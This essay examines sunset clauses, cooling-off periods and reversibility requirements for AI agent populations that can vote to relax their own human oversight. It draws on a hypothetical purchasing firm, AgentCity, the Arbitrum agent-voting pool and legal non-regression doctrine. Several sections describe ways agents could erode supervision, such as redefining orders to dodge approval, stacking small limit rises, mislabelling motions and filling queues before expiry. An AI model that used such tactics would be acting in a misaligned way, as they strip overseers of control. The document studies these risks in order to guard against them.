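# Sunset clauses, cooling-off periods and reversibility requirements for relaxing human oversight of AI agents

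## AI agents that vote on their own supervision

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation without asking for instructions at every step. The user sets the purpose, and the agent chooses actions such as searching, writing messages, running programs and placing orders. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, describe such systems as delegated decision-makers. The term rightly emphasises the difficulty that someone has handed over authority and wants to keep control of it.

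Human oversight is the ability of people to see what agents do, to approve or refuse it, to stop it, and to withdraw the agents' authority. People can have some of these abilities without the others. A company may log every action an agent takes and still let it act without approval. A manager may be able to stop an agent but have no way to find out that it needs stopping. People may first lose the ability to see what agents do. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that no person will ever see most dealings between agents of different owners. A rule change that reduces oversight in any respect is a relaxation, and one that increases oversight without reducing it in any respect is a tightening.

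Agents that work together need rules about who takes which task, how much each may spend and what happens when two of them disagree. An agent population here means a group of agents that share standing rules and can vote to change them. The rules are written in a text that every agent receives, or in program code that every action has to pass through. From time to time, the software shows the agents the current rules, invites amendments, collects the votes and updates the rules if enough agents agree. For example, *Internal vs. External* (2026) gives each agent the current rules and a summary of the group's performance, then asks whether to add, modify or repeal anything. An agent must justify any change it proposes, and it may skip its turn. If some of the rules concern supervision, the agents can vote to change how they are supervised.

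Writers on the subject often call the top layer of such rules a constitution. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) defines a constitution for a population of agents as a set of enforceable higher-order rules that bind every agent admitted to the group, whoever built it, and that control how lower rules are created, changed and removed. Amending the higher rules takes a more demanding procedure than amending ordinary ones (lawyers call this entrenchment), and mechanisms separate from the agents enforce them. The word "constitution" can mislead because Anthropic also uses it for an 84-page document it published to shape the conduct of its model Claude. At an event covered in Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out that Anthropic itself accepts that this document does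 not come from those it governs.

### How real this is

So far, rule by agents exists mostly as proposals and experiments. The most general account is *Self-governing systems* (2025), by the computer scientists Jeremy Pitt and Asimina Mertzani and the political scientist Josiah Ober. They consider groups of people and software agents that live under rules they have agreed among themselves and can change. They say such a group needs, among other things, a procedure for modifying the rules while the system runs and limits on what the group may decide for itself. One of their reasons is an old puzzle about rules that permit their own amendment, which is that unrestricted self-modification tends to end in paradox, inconsistency or gaps. They also want enforceable guardrails against anyone who gains power under a temporary arrangement and then declines to give it up. They hold that human values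 take priority so long as AI systems are not persons. The paper is conceptual and tests none of these ideas, and its examples are modest, such as an office where an energy-saving agent might turn off the heating while the staff try to keep warm.

AgentCity is a much more detailed design. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, start from agents that belong to different owners and meet on the open internet, where no single firm can impose rules on all of them. Their answer is to divide power. Agents make the working rules, ordinary deterministic software carries them out, and humans judge the results. The rules take the form of smart contracts, meaning programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read and that run as written, and they come in three tiers:

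- Foundational contracts set the mandate and the hard constraints. Humans write them and no agent can alter them.
- Meta-contracts lay down the procedures for legislating, executing and judging. In the current design humans write these too, and agents cannot touch them.
- Operational contracts settle how to divide a piece of work, with what budget, by what deadline and to what standard. Here the agents legislate.

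An operational proposal needs five sponsors. After a structured debate, each agent casts one vote ranking all the options, and the result counts only if at least 60% of the agents take part. Software then checks the winning option against the foundational contract. A clerk agent uses a template to turn it into code, and a final check compares the code with what the agents approved. Humans keep a public audit trail and a panel that can freeze operations, punish the owners of misbehaving agents and amend the constitution.

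This arrangement is one way to avoid having agents vote on their own supervision. They control what work gets done but have no say over the rules used to judge them. One drawback is that the right amount of oversight may change as agents prove reliable, and the agents hold much of the information about which checks are unnecessary. The boundary is also blurry, because AgentCity puts budgets on the agents' side and freeze thresholds on the human side, and a spending limit that triggers human approval has something of both. Ruan and Zhang concede that if the human panel fails and most of the agents turn hostile, the architecture offers no further protection. How well it works in less extreme cases is unknown, because they report only a five-agent pilot with mock contracts and describe the main experiments as still in progress.

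Simulations have gone further than the designs in letting agents govern. In *Emergence World* (2026), agents can amend their founding constitution if 70% of them agree. In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write, test and vote on laws in executable code, then live under them.

No deployed system appears to let AI agents vote on binding rules for their own supervision. The nearest cases come from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members use blockchain tokens to vote on how to run a piece of software and spend a shared treasury. *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance*, by the developer blockful, describes AI delegates that read ENS DAO's proposals and vote according to biases declared in advance. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 proposals from eight large DAOs, but only in simulation. Schneider's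 *Constitutional agents for online governance* proposes reversing the roles, so that the people of an online community write and amend the rules and an agent applies them.

The fullest record concerns Arbitrum, a blockchain network with its own DAO. In September 2024 the DAO lent the voting power of 7,000,000 of its ARB tokens for one year to a pool run by the company Event Horizon, to give small holders a real say. Few of them voted. In 2025 Event Horizon moved all voting in the pool to AI agents. Each person had one agent, which asked for their wishes in a chat and then voted. Over a hundred agents were soon voting, and owners could override their own agents. L2BEAT, an organisation that also votes in the DAO, liked the experiment but objected that nobody had approved the switch to agents. It asked members to choose between keeping the loan, cutting it to 100,000 ARB and ending it. In the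 forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, the tally for Event Horizon's own community shows 189 votes for the cut, 25 for no change and 3 for ending the loan. The wider DAO also chose the cut.

A pool of agents backed a large reduction of its own power, but this result deserves little weight. The agents were proxies with instructions, and the tally does not separate what owners had asked for from what agents inferred. The ballot also covered only the size of the agents' vote, not their supervision. It may be more telling that the biggest loosening of oversight in the episode, the replacement of people by agents at the moment of voting, happened without a DAO vote.

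### Two hundred purchasing agents

In a hypothetical case, a firm has turned its purchasing over to two hundred AI agents, which compare suppliers, negotiate and place orders. Under their standing rules, a human must approve every order above $10,000. The agents can amend those rules by majority vote, and a motion comes up to raise the limit to $100,000.

The motion is a relaxation because it removes human approval for orders between the two figures, even though it keeps the logs, the stop switch and the firm's power to take the agents off the job. The baseline, the level of oversight that applies again if the relaxation ends, is human approval for orders above $10,000.

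Suppose that no agent is plotting and each votes for whatever it estimates will serve the firm best. One reason the motion could still pass easily is that approvals are slow. A $30,000 packaging order sits in a queue until a manager gets to it, holding up the production line. Almeida and colleagues make the general point that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace with systems that act at machine speed. Every agent runs into these delays every week, and they show up in the performance figures.

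A clean record doesn't show that the check adds nothing. Suppose managers have looked at the last 2,000 orders between $10,000 and $100,000 and found nothing wrong with any of them. At the usual 95% level of confidence, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 2,000. It also provides little evidence about orders that nobody reads, because dishonest suppliers may well have kept away knowing that a human would read these.

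The agents cannot observe the cost of a failure that has not happened yet, and no log records it. Agents built on the same model are likely to share weaknesses. If one forged supplier record fooled all two hundred at once, and each placed a single order just under the limit, the firm could lose about $2 million under the old rule and about $20 million under the new one. The wording of the agents' prompt can make them even less likely to consider such a failure. The prompt in *Internal vs. External* lists four considerations: whether rules have proved unhelpful, why agents are being eliminated, where gaps lead to poor outcomes, and how to balance survival against productivity. Purchasing agents given a similar prompt would see the delays but have no reason to think about the forged record.

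Voting does not correct a blind spot that the agents share. Majorities are good at cancelling out independent errors, but the errors of two hundred agents with the same data are not independent. A vote of 190 to 10 might be little better evidence than the opinion of one agent.

The motion may still be right, since perhaps the managers do approve everything without scrutiny and $100,000 is the sensible figure. In that case, a flat ban on relaxing oversight would make the firm keep a useless check forever. But a plain majority rule exposes the firm to a mistake that nobody is in a position to notice. The three devices below attempt to let the firm try the change and still be able to reverse it.

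### Expiry, delay and reversibility

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. The firm might accept the $100,000 limit for ninety days. On the ninety-first day the limit would return to $10,000 without a vote and without anyone having to spot a problem first. Keeping the higher limit would require a decision to renew, and if the same agents can make that decision by the same majority, the clause may do little more than schedule another vote. Arbitrum's loan had a sunset clause. Event Horizon had asked for the tokens subject to a "non-optimistic 1-year renewal", which means that continuing the loan would take a positive vote and silence would not count as consent. Shreves reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that the year ran out around September 2025 and the members did not renew.

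A waiting period, or cooling-off period, puts a fixed time between the adoption of a change and its taking effect, or between two votes on it. With a wait of fourteen days, the firm's managers could read the motion, pull the order data and object while the old limit still applied. Without a wait, a change that agents adopt quickly can take effect before any human has heard of it. Event Horizon advertised that agents could get through an entire voting process in minutes. The company also planned to let a committee of the DAO veto the pool's votes for 22 hours after they closed. Where the rules are code, software called a timelock can enforce the wait by preventing an approved change from executing until a set time has passed. The wait only helps if somebody is paying attention during it and has the power to say no.

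A reversibility requirement allows a relaxation only if the firm can restore the baseline in practice, within a stated time and at a stated cost. Changing the limit from $100,000 back to $10,000 in the rule book takes seconds, but the old limit would exist only on paper if the firm had meanwhile moved its approvers to other jobs, deleted the approval step from its ordering software and signed a stack of year-long contracts at $90,000 each. To meet the requirement, the firm would have to keep some approvers and the software step in place, and perhaps run a drill to show that orders can go through them again within two days. Reversal was easy for Arbitrum because the DAO had delegated its tokens, not given them away. According to a later post in the same forum thread, the committee started a transaction after the vote to return 6,900,000 ARB to the treasury, though this did not undo the votes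 that the pool had already cast with those tokens.

### Ending a safeguard and ending an exemption

The sunset clauses discussed here end an exemption from a safeguard, so full oversight returns when the exemption expires. The more familiar sunset clauses in legislation end a law, which reduces protection if the law is itself a safeguard.

Two versions of the purchasing rule show the difference. The first requires a human to approve every order above $10,000 until 31 December. The second allows agents to place orders of up to $100,000 without approval until 31 December. If the renewing body fails to act in time, because it lacks a quorum, splits evenly or forgets, the first version leaves the firm with no approval requirement at any price on 1 January, while the second leaves it with required approval for orders above $10,000.

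Whether a sunset clause applies to a safeguard or to an exemption also changes who gains from obstruction. A bloc of agents that wants less supervision can get it by blocking the renewal vote if the safeguard is what expires, but has to win that vote if the exemption is what expires. The distinction also changes how to read legislatures' experience with temporary laws. If legislators renew nearly everything that comes before them, that is reassuring for temporary safeguards but suggests that temporary exemptions would usually be renewed too.

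## Deciding which rule changes weaken oversight

If the two hundred purchasing agents vote to keep order records for two years instead of one, the new rule can take effect immediately and permanently. Raising the $10,000 approval limit would weaken oversight, so that change must go through a cooling-off period, have an expiry date and be reversible. Someone must first decide whether each motion weakens oversight, and many motions are harder to classify than these two.

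### Five dimensions of oversight

Human oversight of the purchasing agents has at least five dimensions:

- what people can see, such as orders, messages to suppliers and logs
- what needs a person's approval before it happens
- what people can stop or cancel, including the agents' authority to buy
- how fast people learn of a problem and can act on it
- what staff do the work, meaning how many people, with what skills and how much time for each order

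A change is therefore a relaxation if it lowers any of the five, even if it raises the other four. Changes that affect none of them, such as spelling corrections, are neutral, and the devices do not apply to them.

A dimension of oversight can seldom be measured by a single number. An approval rule covers a set of orders, so the safest way to compare two rules is to compare the sets they cover. Approval has not fallen if every order that needed a manager's approval before still needs it. Changing the rule from "all orders above $10,000" to "all orders above $8,000" passes this test, though the firm would need more reviewing hours to spend as long on each order. Changing it to "all orders from new suppliers" fails, even if managers end up approving more orders in total, because a $50,000 order from an existing supplier would no longer need approval.

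Armesto and Kolb (2026) prove in *Toward a Science of Intent* that some rule changes cannot expand what an agent may do without asking. In their model, an agent may take an action without asking if the action meets certain conditions on the task, the evidence, the method and the authority. If each revised condition implies the one it replaces, the agent can do nothing without asking that it could not do before. This guarantee fails when a revision adds an action, a role or a tool, or splits one action into several. Armesto and Kolb also note that an institution may allow two steps separately but forbid them together, as when the same person drafts a payment and approves it. Comparing the rules one step at a time would miss a change that weakens control over such sequences.

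### Why mixed changes have no ranking

Suppose a motion would raise the limit to $20,000 but hold every order for an hour so that a manager can cancel it. This weakens approval and strengthens the power to stop. The firm could score each dimension from 0 to 10. If everyone agrees that approval drops from 8 to 6 while stopping rises from 3 to 6, the total rises by one point. But someone might reasonably count approval double, because a manager who has to say yes must at least open the order, and then the total falls by one point. The scores don't show which weighting is right, so whoever picks the weights decides whether the three devices apply to the motion.

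If every mixed change counts as a relaxation, nobody has to assign weights to its parts. Some changes that improve oversight on balance will then be subject to a cooling-off period, a sunset clause and a reversibility requirement. This is tolerable because none of these devices forbids a change. The rule also gives proposers a reason to split their packages. The one-hour hold is a tightening on its own and could start immediately, so only the higher limit would have to go through the devices. Splitting fails when one half depends on the other, for instance if managers have time to watch the cancellation queue only because they spend fewer hours on approvals.

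A bigger worry is that almost any change might count as relaxing oversight. A new log format, for example, slightly reduces visibility if it makes one field slower to find. If nearly every proposed change is labeled a relaxation, managers will stop paying attention to the label. Exempting trivial changes would reduce the number of labels, but a series of trivial changes can add up to a significant loss of oversight.

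### Non-regression in law

Lawyers have also had to decide which rule changes weaken protections, under a principle called non-regression. *Preserving Environmental Safeguards in the Anthropocene* (Pecchioli, 2024) describes the principle as a requirement that existing legal guarantees for the environment should not diminish over time and should improve where possible. *Non-Regression and Progression*, an entry on the United Nations legal portal InforMEA, gives a stricter definition that places protective environmental rules among those that nobody may revoke.

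The non-regression principle is less established than its supporters suggest. *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections* (Mitchell and Munro, 2023) traces it to the North American trade agreement of 1992, whose drafters worried that countries would attract factories by weakening their environmental laws. More than 150 states have since accepted a similar clause in at least one investment agreement. In domestic law, however, Mitchell and Munro find the principle only in France, Belgium, Hungary and several Latin American countries.

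The European Union's version of non-regression concerns judges. In *Repubblika* (2021), a Maltese association challenged the prime minister's decisive power over judicial appointments. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a member state may not change its laws in ways that reduce protection of the rule of law, because respect for that value is a condition of enjoying the rights of membership. Leloup, Kochenov and Dimitrovs, in *Opening the door to solving the 'Copenhagen dilemma'?*, credit the judgment with introducing non-regression into EU law.

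Malta nonetheless won on the point. When it joined the EU, the prime minister could appoint anyone who met the constitution's eligibility conditions. A 2016 reform left the final choice with the prime minister but added an independent committee to assess candidates, and required the prime minister to give parliament reasons for passing over the committee's candidates. The Court considered that the reform strengthened judicial independence. It still had to ask separately whether Maltese judges were independent enough, because a comparison with the past can show only that things have not got worse. Likewise, classifying later changes to the purchasing firm's rules will not reveal whether $10,000 was a foolish limit from the start.

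### Hard cases

Redefining a term can weaken oversight even when the approval rule stays the same. Suppose a manager must approve any order over $10,000, and an "order" means everything the firm buys under one contract. If the agents vote to count each delivery as an order instead, a $90,000 contract with ten deliveries becomes ten orders of $9,000, and no manager sees any of them. A reader who looks only at the approval rule will miss this. The firm can catch it by replaying last quarter's purchases under both definitions and listing every purchase that loses its human approval. Even one such purchase shows that the change weakens oversight. The replay is imperfect because it relies on past behaviour, and agents may divide their purchases differently once doing so avoids approval.

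**A smaller reviewing budget.** If five managers share 120 orders a day and each spends six hours reviewing, they have fifteen minutes per order. With two managers, that falls to six minutes. The same orders still need approval, but the change is a relaxation because staff is one of the dimensions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) notes that a reviewer with too much material and too little time may be providing only a rubber stamp. Agents can face this decision wherever they vote on budgets, as they do in AgentCity. If the firm's directors make the cut, oversight still falls, but there is no agent vote for the devices to restrain.

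Suppose AI agents need a manager's approval for purchases above $10,000. Prices double, so a purchase that used to cost $6,000 now costs $12,000 and needs approval. The agents propose raising the limit to $20,000, which would send managers the same purchases as before. It is unclear whether this counts as relaxing oversight. Mitchell and Munro describe a similar problem with an Australian renewable energy law, which set a target for 2020 both as 20% of electricity and as 41,000 gigawatt-hours. Forecasters had overestimated demand, and the legislature later cut the second figure to 33,000 while keeping the 20% target. The change weakened the law as measured in gigawatt-hours but not as a share of electricity.

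The best answer is to decide in advance whether the spending limit is a plain dollar figure or follows prices. If managers write a price index into the baseline, increases under the index are not rule changes. If the baseline is a plain dollar figure, raising it is a relaxation, however reasonable the increase. Oversight can also weaken under a fixed limit, which is harder to catch. When prices fall or agents start buying in smaller lots, less spending needs a manager's approval, even though nobody has proposed a rule change. Only a regular count of how much spending managers actually approve would show this.

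The agents propose software that reads every order, including those below $10,000, and forwards suspicious ones to a manager. Human oversight means what people can do, so replacing the managers' approvals with this software would relax it, even though the software might well catch more fraud than the managers do. People would no longer approve most large orders, and they might also lose the skill of reviewing them. Adding the software while keeping the managers' approvals would tighten oversight.

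French judges have been more lenient on a similar question. French law allows environmental protection only to improve, in light of current knowledge. In *Fédération Allier Nature* (2017), the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, considered a decree on motor-racing tracks and leisure facilities. Large projects had previously needed an environmental assessment in every case, but under the decree an authority would screen them and require one only where warranted. The court held that this was not in itself a regression, since projects likely to have notable effects would still be assessed. But the decree also exempted projects below certain sizes from screening altogether. The court annulled those thresholds because even a small racetrack can do notable harm if it is beside a fragile habitat.

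By that reasoning, the monitoring tool might not count as a relaxation. But the stricter definition seems safer for agents, because the French court could rely on a public authority to do the screening, whereas the firm would rely on software and nobody would see what it missed.

If managers have scheduled a lower limit for January and the agents vote in December to postpone it until June, the vote weakens oversight even though the current limit stays in place. The Belgian Constitutional Court rejected the argument that such a delay changes nothing when Brussels postponed a stricter phase of its low-emission zone. According to PwC Legal's *No U-turn on LEZ*, the court measured the change against the standards the region had already adopted for January 2025, whether or not it had applied them yet. By the same reasoning, extending a temporary relaxation is itself a relaxation, because full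 oversight was already due to return.

### Ten small steps

Suppose a firm considers any increase of less than 25% in a limit too minor to need a sunset clause, cooling-off period or reversibility requirement. Its agents then raise the limit ten times, by 20% each time.

| Rise | New limit | Compared with the previous limit | Compared with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $12,000 | +20% | +20% |
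| 2nd | $14,400 | +20% | +44% |
| 5th | $24,883 | +20% | +149% |
| 9th | $51,598 | +20% | +416% |
| 10th | $61,917 | +20% | +519% |

Ten rises of 20% take the limit from $10,000 to about $61,900, and the tenth alone adds more than the original limit. All ten are exempt if the firm compares each rise with the limit just before it, but only the first is exempt if the firm compares them with the original $10,000.

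The choice of baseline matters even without an exemption, because it determines the limit that applies after a relaxation ends. When the tenth rise expires, the limit returns to $51,598 if every rise sets a new baseline, or to $10,000 if the original baseline still applies.

Belgian courts have dealt with half of this problem. Mossoux's *L'arrêt « CWASS » du Conseil d'État* reproduces and discusses a 2019 ruling on a decree that cut aid for disabled people in Wallonia. The decree made most recipients pay 10% of the cost, reduced the aid for a bed from €1,300 to €800, and dropped items such as intercoms and motorised garage doors. Belgian law forbids only significant reductions without a good public reason, and the claimants had not shown that every cut was significant on its own. The Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, judged the cuts together because disabled people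 often need several aids at once, and it annulled the decree. It did not count compensation that the government only intended to provide. A firm should likewise not count a monitoring tool that the agents promise to add later.

However, the Council compared the decree only with the rules immediately before it. That comparison captures the combined effect of ten cuts in one decree, but if the same cuts were spread over ten decrees a year apart, each might be upheld. Hachez (2013), in *Le principe de standstill en matière de droits fondamentaux*, reports that when Belgian courts use a moving baseline, they generally compare a new rule with the previous one, without asking whether protection was once higher. She also doubts that courts should examine a reduction only if it is significant.

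A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it doesn't protect anything added after its date. Hachez describes a 2013 case about students' access to course materials, in which the Belgian Constitutional Court compared a new law with the position in 1983, when the relevant treaty took effect for Belgium. The court found that colleges had no duty in 1983 to put materials on their intranets, but Hachez points out that intranets date from the early 1990s.

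The purchasing firm can avoid both problems by comparing each proposed change with the rule in force and with the original baseline. The first comparison shows the direction of the change, so if managers have since lowered the limit to $5,000, a motion to return to $10,000 is a relaxation. The second shows how far the agents have moved the limit in total, and any exemption should depend on that total. Only the people in charge of the agents should be able to move the baseline, and only by an explicit decision. If it moved automatically after several renewals, the agents could still get all ten steps if they waited long enough.

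### Who classifies

The agents voting on a motion know it best, but they also want it to pass. Human rule-makers have the same conflict of interest. A consultation summary from France's Commissariat général records 3,248 comments that mentioned non-regression in objecting to a draft decree that would end automatic environmental assessment for some projects. The department in charge replied that there was no regression because the projects would still face case-by-case screening. That may be correct, and it fits the 2017 ruling, but the department was judging its own draft. Some agents might mislabel a motion on purpose, but agents can also do so honestly. If they all think a check is useless, they will tend to see its removal as a routine change.

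Software has no stake in the result and can compare two dollar limits perfectly. It could also apply Armesto and Kolb's condition, at least where the rules are written in a formal language, although their paper is conceptual and doesn't test such a checker. But software misses what lies outside the formal rules. A program that compares approval limits won't detect that three reviewers have left. It may also pass the new definition of "order", because the limit is unchanged.

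A human can notice both, but humans are slow and agents can produce many motions. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a fleet of agents generates more approval requests than people can meaningfully review, and the same could happen with classification requests. A manager with a long approval queue also has a personal interest in classifying a higher limit as a technical adjustment.

A sensible arrangement would have software and a human, rather than the voters, decide which motions are relaxations. The software uses staffing figures among its inputs and clears a motion only if it can prove that the motion lowers nothing on any dimension. Every other motion counts as a relaxation unless a human who does not work in the approval queue decides otherwise. When the software is unsure, this default causes an unnecessary wait rather than the loss of a safeguard. The proposer has to compare all five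 dimensions before and after the change, much as Belgium's Council of State, according to Hachez, expects claimants to compare the old and new legal positions point by point. The human remains the weak point, because a persuasive but incomplete comparison could still get a relaxation through.

A rule change also has to be classified before it takes effect. Courts usually classify changes afterwards, and they are slow. The Walloon government adopted its decree in June 2015, but the Council of State didn't annul it until February 2019 and let its effects stand until May. During a delay of almost four years, two hundred agents could place a very large number of orders.

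### Does the asymmetry protect bad oversight?

If tightening is easy and loosening is hard, checks will accumulate, including useless ones and some that do harm by using up reviewers' attention. People may also respond by setting weaker rules in the first place. Mitchell and Munro report that New Zealand and Canada raised this concern about environmental non-regression, fearing that states would adopt lower standards to keep room for later changes. A manager who expects a strict limit to be permanent may likewise start with a loose one.

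The devices still allow rules to be loosened, which partly answers the objection. Even in law, non-regression is rarely an absolute ban. Sulyok (2023) explains that Hungarian doctrine lets a legislature weaken environmental protection when this is strictly necessary for a competing right or constitutional aim and proportionate to it. Van Eeckhoutte and Burssens (2021), in *Het standstill-beginsel houdt een verscherpte materiële en formele motiveringsplicht in*, read the Belgian principle as a heightened duty to give reasons. The purchasing agents face a lighter requirement. They can have their $100,000 limit for ninety days if it can be undone, and the managers can make it the new baseline if it works well. Managers who fear getting stuck with a strict rule can adopt it for a trial period, after which the limit returns to the baseline and no lower.

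The definition also stops some harmful tightening. If the agents vote to lower the limit to $1,000 without adding reviewers, each order gets less attention, so the change is mixed and counts as a relaxation. Managers who have just discovered a fraud could still impose the lower limit the same afternoon, because the devices restrict the agents' votes, not the managers' decisions.

The rest of the reply depends on costs. Suppose that approvals between $10,000 and $100,000 cost the firm $50,000 a quarter in delays, and that the higher limit would add $18 million to the loss from a forged supplier record. If the managers would catch the forgery, the check is worth keeping when the chance of such an attack in a given quarter is above about 1 in 360. A few years without an attack can't show whether the risk is that high or ten times lower, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on those who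 want to loosen the rule. But a check could easily cost more than it saves. When a check is expensive and guards against a small, recoverable loss, putting the burden of proof on those who want to remove it wastes money, and the managers should remove it without waiting for the agents to ask.

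## Automatic expiry of a relaxation

A sunset clause, or expiry clause, specifies the term of the relaxation, the review before it ends, who can renew it, the majority they need, and the rule that applies if it expires. The purchasing firm's clause might let agents place orders of up to $100,000 without approval until 31 March. Two weeks before that date, the managers would get a report on how the higher limit has worked. The limit would continue for another ninety days only if at least three of the five managers voted for it. Otherwise, every order above $10,000 would need approval again from 1 April.

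An expiry clause can fail if one part of it is badly drafted. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), a study of expiring US laws, argues that people will treat a law as permanent if its end is far enough away. A firm whose agents needed no approvals for ten years would sensibly close its approval desk, and would then have little capacity to resume approvals when the relaxation ended. If the agents write the review themselves, managers get only the agents' account. The ordering software also has to be set to restore the $10,000 limit automatically on 1 April.

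### Arrangements that resemble an expiry clause

Several other arrangements also sound temporary, but they leave the firm in different positions when everyone forgets about them.

| Arrangement | What ends it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry clause | A date | The $10,000 limit returns |
| Review clause | A decision after the review | The $100,000 limit stays |
| Pilot | A date, if the firm has set one | The trial stops, or drifts on |
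| Conditional authorisation | A failed condition | The $10,000 limit returns once software detects the failure |
| Expiring agent | A date or a finished purpose | The agent stops, but the $100,000 limit stays in the rules |

A review clause requires someone to review the higher limit by a certain day, but the limit doesn't lapse on that day. If the manager responsible is on holiday, or writes a critical report that nobody reads, agents can go on placing $100,000 orders.

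A pilot limits how much of the firm a change affects. Suppose only twenty of the two hundred agents get the higher limit. A forged supplier record that fooled every agent once would then cost about $3.8 million, compared with $20 million if all of them had it. An expiry clause does not reduce that loss while the relaxation is in force. The pilot also leaves 180 agents under the old rule for comparison. It still needs an end date, so the firm would do well to combine it with an expiry clause.

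An authorisation can also end when a condition fails, whatever the date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it, up to a maximum that a person sets. For example, testing a trading agent in calm markets gives little evidence of how it will behave in a crash, so when the market is no longer calm, the software cuts the agent's limits or requires human approval. This happens even though nobody has edited a policy. New evidence can restore the authority later.

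Each change in authority also gets a new version number. If an order approved under version 41 is still in the queue when version 42 lowers the limit, the software rejects it as stale. An ordinary expiry date needs the same check, or agents could fill the queue on the evening of 31 March. Shajari has tested the design only with a trading setup and a simulated broker. A more basic limitation is that the software can react only to conditions somebody thought to monitor, whereas an expiry date ends the relaxation even if nobody is monitoring for the problem.

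### When the agent itself expires

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI propose giving the agent itself an expiry date. Their agents, called Kami (Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence), would be small AI systems that each serve one community. RadicalxChange's *Civic AI Launches at Oxford* (2026) announced the project in March.

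Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, imagines a county historical society whose Kami answers questions about old deeds and newspapers. The Kami's charter runs for three years, after which the Kami retires unless the society's board votes to renew it, but the archive stays. Civic AI, the project's website, recommends putting the purpose, resource caps and end date in a contract that the infrastructure enforces, and practising a handover twice a year. Tang describes a Kami as "retirable by a contract" and says it goes away when it is no longer needed, which is closer to a condition than a date.

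Putting an expiry date on the system itself is a good way to stop it from outliving its usefulness, but it doesn't restore oversight of the system's replacement. If two hundred new purchasing agents took over on 1 April, they would have the same $100,000 limit as the old ones, because the limit is part of the standing rules. Under Civic AI's succession plans, a new Kami can inherit its predecessor's duties and institutional records, but not its histories with individuals. A community that renews a Kami or appoints a successor would have to decide separately whether to renew any exemption the old one had.

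An expiring rule leaves open whether the agent will accept the end of its own authority. Tang and Green's project, Civic AI, addresses this question. It argues that an agent built on an ethics of care would treat its own shutdown as success, since the community no longer needs it. This aim is derived from moral philosophy, and we can't infer from it how such agents would vote on a motion to renew their powers.

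### Testing the case for expiry

The argument for expiry is that it puts the burden of proof on those who want less oversight, forces a decision after evidence has arrived, and makes inaction safe.

**The burden of proof.** Gersen observes that permanent and temporary laws differ formally only in their default. The default matters so much in a legislature because passing a bill is hard and blocking one is easier. Elbridge Gerry made this argument when the first US Congress debated an end date for a tariff law. Without the date, he said, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal.

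This argument is much weaker for agents, because they can vote in minutes with almost no effort. If two hundred agents decide everything by simple majority and all of them vote, it takes 101 votes either to repeal a permanent relaxation or to renew a temporary one. The default affects the outcome only if they tie or don't hold a vote. For the clause to shift the burden of proof, renewal has to be harder than winning an ordinary agent vote, either because someone other than the agents decides or because it requires a larger majority.

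An expiry date makes a firm decide again on a relaxation after it has seen evidence of the effects. The US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in the *Federalist Papers*, arguing that Congress would have to debate the army afresh each time and that the opposition would alert the public if the majority went too far. Gersen finds this argument plausible but unproven. Legislators may pass a temporary law that they would have refused as a permanent one, and they may examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal. If agents or managers do the same, expiry clauses could leave the firm with more relaxations than it would have had without them. Compulsory reviews are also not always useful. From 1976 onwards, half the American states adopted laws that ended government agencies unless legislators reviewed and continued them. According to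 Gersen, these laws soon fell out of favour because the reviews cost a lot and seemed to achieve little.

The evidence may also be about the wrong thing. Suppose the agents place 600 orders between $10,000 and $100,000 in ninety days and none goes wrong. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200, so this is weaker evidence than the 2,000 clean orders the managers had before they started. Rare attacks are even harder to learn about. Even if the chance of a forged supplier record were 1 in 36 per quarter, ten times the rate at which the approval check pays for itself in the earlier example, there would be a 97% chance of seeing none in a single quarter.

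After ninety days, the firm will know how much faster packaging orders arrive, but it will learn about the risk only if it looks for it. Managers could read a random sample of the orders that no longer need approval and give the agents forged supplier records to see how many they accept. Without such checks, a review mostly confirms what the agents already knew when they proposed the change.

Whether it is safe to let a measure expire by default depends on what lapses and what harm follows. Kentucky's legislature limited a governor's disaster orders to thirty days unless it extends them. Schwab (2026) counts sixteen states that have shifted emergency powers from governors to legislatures, and warns that a part-time legislature may not return in time, which could stall the state's response and federal aid. In that case, the safeguard against an overbearing governor would work as intended but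 might harm people in the disaster area.

The purchasing firm faces a milder version of this problem. If the higher limit lapses on 1 April, every order above $10,000 goes back into the queue. If the queue would stop the production line, the managers will be under pressure to renew the higher limit regardless of the report's findings. A lapse is a credible default only if the firm can keep running under the lower limit, so the managers should arrange their approval hours before the vote.

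Inaction can also do harm before a relaxation expires. Gersen points out that opponents of a short-lived law have little reason to fight for early repeal, since they can wait and block its renewal more easily. A manager who notices odd invoices in week three may likewise wait until week thirteen to raise them. The managers should be able to end a relaxation on any day, without asking the agents.

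### A simple model

Let each term last T months and let r be the renewal rate, meaning here the probability that the renewing body continues the relaxation each time it comes up. The relaxation certainly gets its first term. It gets a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on. Its expected life is therefore

T + rT + r²T + … = T/(1 − r).

| Term | Renewal rate | Expected life |
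|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 | 60 months |
| 3 months | 0.9 | 30 months |
| 6 months | 0.8 | 30 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 12 months |
| 3 months | 0.95 | 60 months |

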